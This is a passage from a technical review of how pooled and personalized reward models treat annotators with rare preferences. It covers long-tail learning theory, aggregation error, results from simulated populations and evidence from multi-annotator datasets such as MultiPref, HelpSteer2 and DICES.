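However, Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, and models still perform poorly on rarer ones. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works in the index they used. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, 30 times as many as DeepSeek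 V4 Pro. What happened to the BLOOM estimate is a reason to treat this figure cautiously. Even so, both studies found that larger models store rarer facts.

### Why the tail takes so much data

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, shows why progress on a long tail is slow, using a learner that only memorises. If item $i$ has frequency $\theta_i$, the expected error after $n$ samples is

$$E_n=\sum_i \theta_i(1-\theta_i)^n.$$

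Each term is the chance that the next case is item $i$ multiplied by the chance that item $i$ was missing from the training data. The learner soon covers the common items, and most of the remaining error comes from items with frequencies near $1/n$. With ten times as much data, the learner covers those too, but still makes errors on items about ten times rarer.

If the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error falls as a power law in the amount of data $n$, in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data when α = 1 and 2,048 times as much when α = 0.1, which gives a heavier tail. If there were $m$ equally common items, the error would fall exponentially, roughly as $e^{-n/m}$.

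A reward model that improves slowly with more labels may be learning rare cases, or something else may be slowing it down. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls power laws in the data a popular explanation for the power laws that researchers observe when they train language models. But *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that researchers have also found power-law improvement on data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs.

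### Rare inputs and rare judgments

In all of these studies, each input has one correct answer. The question about beekeeping in Scots also has one, so a reward model needs only enough text of that kind and enough capacity to learn from it.

Model size matters because rare inputs compete with common ones for capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 tasks. They prove that the best network of limited width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. A narrow network therefore drops rare tasks, even with unlimited data and even if it could learn each of them alone. A wider network learns the common tasks so well that their gradients shrink and stop overwriting what it has learned about the rare ones. They also found a similar pattern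 in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

A rare preference about a common input creates a different problem. Suppose 100 people compare a numbered list of career advice with a rhyming version, and 5 choose the rhymes. An ideal pooled model ranks the list higher because of aggregation error, and neither more labels nor a larger model changes that. If 10,000 people labelled the pair at the same rate, 500 would choose the rhymes, which is plenty of examples by Feldman's standard, but the other 9,500 would choose the list.

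The majority's gradients also persist in this case, whereas they fade in Huang and colleagues' wider networks. In the earlier example with an 80/20 split, the pooled model's prediction settles at a 74% chance for the majority's choice. At that point, the majority's labels still push the prediction up by 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.74) = 0.128, and the minority's push it down by 0.2 × (0.74 − 0.10) = 0.128. These cancel, so the prediction stays on the majority's side however long training continues.

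In a dataset with one label per pair, a vote for the rhymes may be the only label on its exact input, and a large model can memorise it. But Feldman's extension to noisy labels implies that memorising it helps only when the observed label is more likely than the alternative to be right for similar cases. If 95% of people prefer the list, a model that applied the memorised label to similar pairs would be wrong for those people.

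Long-tail theory is a better guide to personalized reward models than to pooled ones, because personalized models receive information about the person. For such a model, career advice for someone who likes verse is a rare input with a consistent label, so Feldman's argument applies and more data and capacity can help. A prompt that reveals the person's taste can have the same effect.

### When a dissenting label looks like a mistake

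Five votes for the rhymes could come from five people who love verse, or from 100 people who all prefer the list but click the wrong button 5% of the time. The labels on this pair alone would look the same in both cases.

Feldman notes that when a wrong label sits among many similar examples, a learner can infer the right one from the others, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. A method that overrides labels this way will also discard genuine minority preferences. A majority vote removes all five choices of the rhymes, and so does a filter that deletes labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods elsewhere in machine learning also fail to separate valid but unusual examples from errors, so privacy techniques that stop models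 memorising noise remove examples that matter for fairness too.

Developers can distinguish taste from error if they have several labels from the same person. Someone who prefers lists but clicks wrongly 5% of the time, independently on each pair, would choose rhymes over lists in all four of four pairs only about 6 times in a million, while someone who loves verse would do so most of the time. Developers lose this evidence when they merge the labels or discard the record of who gave them.

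### Predictions for reward models

If the errors come from unusual text, reward models should make fewer of them as developers add labels and capacity, though progress may be slow. This should hold even for models trained on pooled labels, because the annotators agree in this case.

On pairs where a minority and the majority prefer opposite responses, a pooled model should become less accurate for the minority as it improves overall. In the 80/20 example, its accuracy for the minority on these pairs should fall from about 50% before training towards 10%. The prediction would be wrong if larger pooled models were more accurate for the minority on these pairs, unless they could infer from the prompts who was asking.

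For a personalized model, the number of people with a rare preference should matter as well as their share of the population. If a researcher doubled the DSP simulation from 500 users to 1,000, kept 5% of them literary, and trained for the same number of steps, the literary users would supply 1,000 pairs instead of 500. Long-tail theory predicts that accuracy would then rise for new users of both kinds, but more for literary users than for academic ones. If accuracy for the literary users did not rise, a shortage of examples would probably not be the main problem, and gradient dominance would become a more likely explanation.

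Filtering out unlikely labels before training a personalized model should lower accuracy more for the minority than for the majority. The same filtering should barely change a pooled model's rankings, which already follow the majority on most pairs where the two groups disagree. If the personalized model's accuracy for the minority holds steady or rises after filtering, most of the deleted labels were probably mistakes.

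## How much accuracy is lost when the rare group is known in advance?

Simulated populations are the easiest place to test how pooled models treat a minority, because the researcher knows who holds the rare preference and can change how many people hold it. In three such populations, pooled reward models were between 30 and 47 percentage points less accurate for the minority than for the majority. One of these experiments also varied the minority's share, and most of the loss appeared as soon as that share fell below half.

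### Changing the mix of two opposed groups

In that experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained reward models based on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. They instructed one group to choose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other to choose the response that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each group had 40 simulated annotators, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Because all 40 followed the same instruction, adding annotators to a group produced more labels without making its preferences more varied.

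They trained a single reward model on the pooled labels at four mixes. The last column below is calculated from the group accuracies and is not in their results.

| Majority : minority | Minority's share | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Published total | Total weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 33% | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
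| 6:1 | 14% | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 9% | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy fell by 21.6 points when the minority's share dropped from a half to a third. It fell by only another 6.8 points when the share dropped from a third to an eleventh, even though that drop was proportionally much larger. If a shortage of labels were the main problem, the second drop should have reduced accuracy more, so this pattern suggests aggregation error.

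The decline after 2:1 may be chance. All eight group accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which is consistent with 250 test pairs per group. With that many pairs, the standard error would be about 3 points for each accuracy and about 4 points for the gap between the two groups. The gap was 24 points at 2:1, 27 at 6:1 and 30 at 10:1, so a constant gap of 27 points would fit all three mixes. The drop between 1:1 and 2:1 is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

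However, aggregation error does not explain everything in the table. On pairs where the two groups want opposite responses, the majority should gain whatever accuracy the minority loses. Between 1:1 and 2:1, the minority lost 21.6 points but the majority gained only 6. Some of the minority's loss must therefore have another source, such as differences between the pairs used to test each group, or chance differences between training runs. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which the groups agree and pairs on which they conflict would help identify the source.

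### Why overall accuracy can hide the loss

The published total is a macro accuracy, so it falls from 0.686 to 0.568 and makes the problem visible. Most developers would instead test on a random sample of their labels, in which the majority also dominates. At 10:1 that gives

$$\frac{10\times0.716+1\times0.420}{11}\approx0.689,$$

which is slightly higher than at 1:1. A developer who tracked only this number would see no harm from the change in mix, although the minority's accuracy had fallen by 28 points. *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models on varied preferences, reports the same weakness in averages that count every example equally. On its data they concealed large differences between demographic groups.

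A similar blind spot can affect the choice of an AI judge, a language model that labels responses in place of human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether such a judge is good enough to use. It includes a simulation with ten annotators split into two groups, with splits ranging from nine against one to five against five. A judge that matched the larger group's preferences passed the test, while one that closely matched the smaller group's rarely did. The first judge could pass even when it was somewhat noisier than the humans, because it still agreed with most of them more often than a randomly chosen annotator would. The difference between the judges disappeared as the groups approached equal size. A developer who used such a test to approve a judge could therefore train a reward model on labels that favor the majority's view.

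### Effects on the trained language model

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu2-7B with their pooled reward models and with others built from two more pairs of opposed groups. In one pair, the majority wanted concise answers and the minority wanted detailed ones; in the other, the majority wanted friendly, humorous answers and the minority wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original Tulu2-7B's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. A win rate below 50% means the original model would have served that group better.

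| Training | Easy / expert | Concise / detailed | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| One reward model per group | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

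Each cell gives the majority's win rate in per cent, followed by the minority's. Averaged over the three pairs of groups, the majority's win rate was 55% at both 1:1 and 10:1, while the minority's fell from 53% to 45%. With 50 prompts, a single win rate can have a standard error of about 7 points, so any one cell is weak evidence. The minority's rate fell in all three columns and ended below 50% in each, which is better evidence.

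The differences are also far smaller than those in reward-model accuracy. One reason may be that the original model is a weak baseline in some respects, so training can improve answers in ways that both groups value. A minority member who gets an answer in the wrong style may still get one that is clearer or more complete than the original model's.

For the last row, Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model for each group and then improved the language model for whichever group was worse off. This raised the minority's average win rate to 57%. But the groups appear to have been equal in size for this method, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the minority averaged 53%.

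The minority can lose out even when its preference is compatible with the majority's. In a smaller test by Chakraborty and colleagues with GPT-2, an older language model, 80% of the labels came from a group that liked positive film reviews and 20% from a group that liked short ones. A review can easily be both, but the model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text that was longer than the minority wanted. Training with a separate reward model for each group produced text that was both positive and short.

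*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) found that the majority preference won at a milder 70/30 split. The researchers took the ten annotators who had labelled the most pairs in a dataset of Reddit post summaries and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. A language model trained directly on the pooled pairs wrote longer summaries than it had before training. The three minority annotators had labelled plenty of pairs, so a shortage of their data is an unlikely explanation. The experiment measured summary length, not reward model accuracy, but the result is what averaging would produce.

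### When only scarcity remains

In a further experiment with film reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues used a separate reward model for each group and varied the minority's share from 20% down to 1%. The majority wanted short text, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and somewhat about length. The researchers scored the generated text by the minority's true preferences. For comparison, text from a model trained on those true preferences instead of estimated ones scored 0.808.

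The minority's score was 0.673 when its share was 20%, and it fell to 0.647 at 10%, 0.628 at 5% and 0.590 at 1%. The decline was gradual, as expected from estimation error. It was also modest, since a twentyfold cut in the minority's share lowered its score by about 12%.

The same method gave erratic results on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted Socratic, step-by-step ones. The minority's score was 0.296 at a share of 20% and 0.317 at 15%, then fell to 0.194 at 10% and 0.137 at 5%, but rose to 0.239 at 1%. Scarcity alone cannot explain why the minority scored higher at 1% than at 5% or 10%. Differences between trained reward models may matter about as much here as the number of labels. Both experiments give only indirect evidence about the reward models' accuracy.

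### Two populations with more than two tastes

Zhao and colleagues report reward-model accuracy directly for the two simulated populations described earlier, Personal-LLM and DSP. They mainly study personalized models, but they also trained a plain Bradley-Terry model with no information about the user. They built it on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters.

| Population | Overall accuracy | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Gap | Slope of accuracy on support rate |
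|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 83.20% | 87.88% | 56.67% | 31 points | 0.77 |
| DSP | 71.67% | 78.76% | 31.47% | 47 points | 0.68 |

For the minority, the plain model did only a little better than chance in Personal-LLM and far worse than chance in DSP.

The difference between the two comes partly from how Zhao and colleagues made the pairs. The Personal-LLM data come from *PersonalLLM* (2024), in which Zollo, Siah and colleagues collected eight answers to each prompt from strong language models and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Zhao and colleagues paired each user's highest-ranked answer with their lowest-ranked one. The lowest-ranked answer sometimes has faults that most other users would dislike too, so even a user with unusual tastes shares many choices with the majority.

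Users in this population have low support rates mainly because the other reward models disagree with their own, not because few users share exactly the same one. Zhao and colleagues drew each user's weights on the ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that add up to one and has a concentration setting that controls how evenly they are spread. Zollo and colleagues found that users already clustered tightly around the ten reward models at a concentration of 0.01, and Zhao and colleagues used 0.001. At that value, nearly every user is a copy of one reward model, and each reward model has about ten copies among the 100 users. The 15 users in the minority may therefore represent only two or three distinct tastes.

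### What an ideal pooled model would score

DSP is simple enough that we can calculate how much of its gap could be due to aggregation error. Each prompt comes with answers in five styles, and each user always prefers the same style. The academic style is the favourite of 60% of users, business of 25%, and entertainment, literature and "normal" of 5% each. Normal answers are those the language model gives when it has no role to play. The rejected answer in each pair comes at random from the other four styles.

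Let $s_i$ be the share of users who prefer style $i$. A pair containing styles $i$ and $j$ can come only from a user who prefers one of the two, and each such user meets the other style a quarter of the time. The chance that style $i$ wins the pair is therefore

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{s_i/4}{s_i/4+s_j/4}=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}=\sigma(\ln s_i-\ln s_j).$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of $\ln s_i$ for each style, so the best single reward is the logarithm of a style's share. That is about −0.5 for academic, −1.4 for business and −3.0 for each of the rest. With unlimited data, a pooled model would learn to score a style by its popularity.

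Such a model correctly predicts every academic user's choices, because the academic style is the most popular. A business user's favourite loses to the academic style and beats the other three, for an accuracy of 75%. The favourite of a user with a rare taste loses to both popular styles and ties with the two other rare ones. Ties count as half a success, so accuracy is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 25%.

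| Preferred style | Share of users | Ideal pooled model | Plain model of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 60% | 100% | about 81% |
| Business | 25% | 75% | about 73% |
| The three rare styles | 15% in total | 25% | 31.5% |
| Academic and business together | 85% | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

Zhao and colleagues combine academic and business users into one majority. The last column lists the two groups separately, using the only figures consistent with the reported majority average, minority accuracy and slope.

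Aggregation error is more than enough to account for the observed gap of 47 points, since the ideal model's gap is almost 68. The real model's mistakes help the minority. When it fails to recognise an academic answer and ranks a rhyming one above it, the ranking is wrong for an academic user but right for a literary one. If the model reversed the ideal ranking at random on 16% of pairs with a popular style, majority accuracy would be 78.8%, as observed, and minority accuracy would be about 33%, close to the actual 31.5%. The real mistakes are spread less evenly, since business users do better than this calculation implies. These results can be explained without an extra penalty for having few labels.

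Improving the pooled model would therefore widen the gap, because raising its overall accuracy from 72% towards the ideal 82.5% would lower its minority accuracy towards 25%.

The calculated result depends heavily on how the pairs were sampled. If the rejected answer were always in the academic style, an ideal pooled model would score 0% for the three rare groups and for business users. If users with rare tastes saw only pairs of two rare styles, the same model would score 50% for them. By contrast, cutting each rare style's share from 5% to 1% and adding the difference to the academic share would leave the rare groups' accuracy at 25%.

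### How far these figures can be trusted

The Personal-LLM minority consists of 15 users with 20 test pairs each, or 300 pairs. If every pair were an independent test, the standard error of the 56.67% accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.567\times0.433}{300}}\approx0.029,$$

or about 3 points. The gap of 31 points is about ten times as large, so sampling error among test pairs cannot account for it. But the same test set is too small to separate two remedies whose minority accuracies differ by 2 or 3 points, and for a single user the standard error is about 11 points. The true uncertainty is also larger than the formula suggests, because users who copy the same reward model tend to be misjudged together. A new draw of 100 users could put a different taste in the minority and give a noticeably different figure. DSP has 75 minority users and, at 20 test pairs each, a standard error of only about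 1 point.

The simulated users in both populations are perfectly consistent, whereas real annotators contradict themselves, and a larger test set would not remove this difference. In the earlier two-group example, if the groups conflict on a share $c$ of pairs and a person follows their own group's view with probability $a$, that person faces an accuracy gap of $(2a-1)c$. The gap is $c$ for people who are perfectly consistent, $0.8c$ for people who are 90% consistent, and $0.6c$ for people who are 80% consistent. Zollo and colleagues state that their simulated users are not meant to represent human behaviour faithfully, and Zhao and colleagues list the lack of any human audit as a limitation.

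The designer also chooses how much the groups conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues gave their groups opposite instructions. In DSP, the two kinds of user who can label a given pair always want opposite answers. Zollo and colleagues chose prompts and answers on which people could reasonably differ, and in their simulated populations the most popular of the eight answers won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts. These designs are useful for testing whether a pooled model fails a minority, but they don't measure how often real users encounter pairs on which they disagree. If two groups of real people conflicted on 10% of pairs and were 90% consistent, the gap from aggregation error would be 8 points.

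It also matters whether a simulated minority has a consistent preference. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) studies image generators and creates "minority" labels by reversing a random share of the choices in a preference dataset. The quality of the generated images fell as the share rose, and at 30% one of the quality scores turned negative. The paper concludes that minority labels harm training, but randomly reversed labels contain no consistent preference for a model to learn. They resemble careless clicks more than the choices of a group that likes rhyming answers, and the paper cautions that real minority labels would not be spread evenly over the data. Its scores also measure general image quality, not whether a minority got what it wanted.

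Results on real conversations can be very different. *P-GenRM*, a personalized model, had 65.2% macro accuracy and 65.3% ordinary accuracy on PRISM, so it was about as accurate for smaller clusters of users as for larger ones. But users in a small cluster don't necessarily want the opposite of what users in a large one want.

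## What do datasets with several annotators per item show?

To measure how often real people disagree about AI responses, and how much of their disagreement reflects stable tastes, researchers need labels from several people on the same item and a record of who gave each one. Simulations cannot provide this evidence, but a few public datasets provide at least part of it. They confirm that models predict unusual annotators less accurately, but they rarely show whether those annotators hold rare views or label carelessly.

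### Five datasets with individual labels

| Dataset | Annotators | Task | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers, some with expert knowledge | Compare two responses | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators in the US | Score each of two responses from 1 to 5 | 3–5 |
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Score responses in their own conversations from 1 to 100 | Usually 1 |
| DICES | People in the US and India | Judge whether a chatbot conversation is safe | 60 or more |
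| Community Alignment | Over 3,000 people in five countries | Choose the best of four responses | At least 10 for some 2,500 prompts, fewer for the rest |

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses and HelpSteer2 about 12,000. Both show which pairs people disagree on, but they are weak evidence about who holds a rare preference. If 5% of annotators share a taste and four random annotators label each pair, only 19% of pairs will have even one annotator with that taste. In 92% of those cases there will be exactly one, and if that annotator disagrees with the other three, the label can't be distinguished from an accidental click.

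The original release of HelpSteer2 was even less useful for this purpose because it excluded the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restored those pairs and published the individual labels for both datasets.

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links each person to many ratings, so researchers can train personalized models on it. But the participants wrote their own prompts and rarely judged the same responses, so researchers can't calculate a support rate directly. They have to infer from separate conversations whether two people have similar tastes, as *P-GenRM* does when it clusters users.

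DICES (Lora Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to the design needed to measure support rates. In one part, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. If 5% of them shared a view, that would be about six people, and a researcher could check whether those six consistently agreed with one another. However, the annotators rated safety rather than choosing between responses, and someone with unusual views about safety doesn't necessarily have unusual preferences about other things, such as career advice.

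Community Alignment, which Meta researchers released in 2025, asks people to choose between responses. Across its 2,500 prompts with ten annotators each, a preference that 5% of people share would have at least two supporters on about 9% of prompts, or roughly 215. That is enough to study a rare preference if it matters on many prompts, but not if it matters only for poetry.

### How often annotators disagree, and why

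Zhang and colleagues call a pair divided when annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

These percentages overstate how often two people disagree, because a pair of responses counts as divided if just one annotator dissents. If each annotator independently departed from the majority 10% of the time, a panel of four would be divided on 34% of pairs, but two random annotators would disagree on only 18%. The lower figure for HelpSteer2 may also reflect its method more than its annotators' tastes. Its annotators scored the two responses separately, so someone who gave both a 4 counts as having no preference.

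To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs with conflicting annotations from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes, and could assign several to one pair.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
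| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

The other two causes, which concern what a model can do and whether it should refuse, each appeared in at most 5% of pairs. Over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. One unclear prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server does, while the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error.

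That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the causes were inferred from the responses rather than by asking the annotators. Many pairs on which all annotators agree also differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. A stronger test would check whether the same annotators kept choosing the shorter response. With 50 pairs per dataset, each percentage also has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

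Even if taste explains most of the disagreement, the tastes may not be rare. Many people like brief answers, for example, and many others like thorough ones. When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, it shows that not everyone shares a preference, but it doesn't show how few people hold it.

People who disagree about which response is better may still find both acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether AI responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three of them judged three responses and could accept any number. At least two responses had majority support on 79% of prompts. Chua and colleagues see this as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives, which picking a single best response would hide. But the raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at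 that rate, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but it doesn't show that their views divide along cultural lines.

### Reward models are just as decisive on divided pairs

If half the population preferred each of two responses, an ideal pooled model would give each about a 50% chance of being preferred, so their scores would be close together. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way. They trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using either merged labels or every individual label. They also tested two much larger reward models, Skywork and Nemotron.

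One of the smaller models learned to predict HelpSteer2's merged helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.22 when they were divided, 1.34 when they were sharply split, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The gap for sharp splits was therefore closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

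The table below gives each model's AUROC and its accuracy in predicting individual labels. AUROC here is the chance that a model's two scores are closer together on a sharply divided pair than on a pair without such a split. It is 1 for a model that always separates the two kinds of pair and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
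|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Score prediction, merged labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Score prediction, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Every AUROC is below 0.5, so the models were, if anything, slightly more decisive on the pairs annotators disagreed on most. The largest model had the lowest AUROC. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two large models on HelpSteer2 because both had trained on parts of it.

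Merging labels cannot be the whole explanation, since training the Bradley-Terry model for MultiPref on every label did not make it better at identifying which pairs would divide people. The model became less confident in general. The average probability it gave its favoured response fell from 79% to 67% where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% where most called a tie. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response were better at identifying divisive pairs, with AUROCs of up to 0.65.

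An ideal pooled model at least predicts a random annotator's choice correctly, but real models often fail to do even this. A language model trained on their scores is rewarded as much for satisfying one side of a divided public as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in an older experiment. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A small reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer, but 0.57 when it had several. If the estimates for prompts with several correct answers clustered near an even split, their narrower range alone could lower the correlation. But the average error was also larger for these prompts, at 26 percentage points compared with 16. The estimates are a rough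 standard because they are guesses about other people's tastes.

### Predicting the annotators who disagree with others

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether algorithms are worse at predicting the ratings of people who disagree with others, and of people who have given few ratings. It covers 46 English datasets in which several annotators rated the same texts, and tests 15 algorithms, ranging from simple averages to text models with a separate output for each annotator.

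They measured disagreement by taking each text a person had rated and finding the share of its other annotators who gave a different rating, then averaging over the texts. This is close to one minus the support rate. They measured sparsity as the share of texts in the dataset that the person had not rated. Each algorithm trained on about 95% of a dataset's ratings and then predicted the rest. To relate a person's prediction error to both traits, they fitted the regression

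$$Y_{mda}=\alpha_{md}+\beta_D Z^D_{da}+\beta_S Z^S_{da}+\gamma Z^C_{da}+\varepsilon_{mda}.$$

Here $Y_{mda}$ is the average squared error of algorithm $m$ for annotator $a$ in dataset $d$, divided by the square of the rating scale's range. The term $\alpha_{md}$ accounts for some algorithms suiting some datasets better. $Z^D$ and $Z^S$ are the annotator's disagreement and sparsity, in standard deviations from the dataset's average, and $Z^C$ adjusts for how many of the annotator's ratings were in the test data.

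| Trait | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 | 0.00000004 |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.16 |

The algorithms therefore predicted people less accurately the more those people disagreed with others. An increase of 0.025 in average squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 equals an increase of 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical prediction that was off by 25 points would then be off by almost 30. On a yes-or-no question, where every wrong answer has a squared error of 1, the same increase would add 2.5 percentage points to the error rate.

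Part of this link is automatic for an algorithm that predicts a text's average rating, since people who disagree with others are further from the average. But the link remained when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out each family of algorithms in turn, including the simple averages, and when they resampled the datasets 10,000 times to check that no single source was responsible. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated users, though the two slopes cannot be compared because they use different units.

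The number of ratings a person gave had no statistically significant link with error, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in this dataset. This result does not show that personal data is useless, because the study compared different people instead of removing ratings from the same people. The researchers also made sure that everyone had at least one rating in the training data before filling the test data, so people with only one or two ratings rarely appeared in the test data, and a problem specific to them would be hard to detect.

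The result provides little evidence about whether having too few labels overall reduces accuracy for a rare view, because Lowmanstone and colleagues measured how many labels each annotator gave, not how many came from like-minded people. An annotator who gives thousands of ratings may still be the only one with their view, while one who gives ten may share a view with hundreds.

The tasks in these datasets only partly resemble comparing AI responses. Annotators rated single texts, many of them social media posts, for hate, emotion, humour or politeness. None of the algorithms was a reward model of the kind developers use to train chatbots, and the largest had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Reward models face the same basic problem of predicting one person's subjective judgment from text and from other people's judgments, but the size of the effect may differ.

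### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Annotators who label at random also disagree with others and are hard to predict, so the regression cannot distinguish them from annotators with clear but unusual views. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the original datasets to record people's true judgments.

In a hypothetical population, nearly everyone chooses the popular response on 90% of pairs. Farid shares the popular view but clicks the other response on a random 30% of pairs. Greta holds an unusual view on 30% of pairs and always follows it. Both agree with a typical annotator 66% of the time, so they have the same support rate. An ideal pooled model would correctly predict 70% of each person's choices.

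The difference appears when they judge the same pairs again. Greta repeats every choice, but Farid repeats only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of his, including the pairs on which he makes the same mistake twice. A model that had learned Greta's taste could predict all her choices, but no model could predict more than 70% of Farid's.

More generally, suppose a person picks their usual response with probability $a$ on every pair. Two independent judgments of the same pair match with probability $R=a^2+(1-a)^2$, which gives

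$$a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}.$$

This $a$ is the highest accuracy any model can reach for that person. Real people are firm about some pairs and unsure about others, which lowers the limit. In the extreme case, where they are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is $R$. A person's rate of repeating choices therefore places the limit between $R$ and $a$.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use stored information about a user, measured this rate. Ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. By the formula, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

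With so few comparisons, the 68% has a standard error of about 5 points. Participants could also rate two responses as about the same, so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to no preference, rather than to the opposite preference. Slight preferences were the least stable, and the researchers later tested models only on pairs where a person had called one response much better. Even so, if MultiPref's annotators are about this consistent, a reward model that predicts 65% of their labels is much closer to the ceiling than its score suggests.

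Annotators who disagree with each other can still be consistent in their own judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were. They agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when they rated some pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings were highly stable. They apparently had different but steady ideas of what makes two texts similar. Rating similarity is not the same as choosing a preferred response, but the result suggests that disagreement in preference data may not be due to carelessness either.

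### Do annotators have preferences to predict?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not record a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on political questions, then quite different ones months later. Some respondents had no opinion but answered to be cooperative, which researchers call a non-attitude. Others formed a view on the spot from whatever seemed important, which is called a constructed preference. If this also happens when people judge AI responses, a personalized model may be trained to match a taste that doesn't exist.

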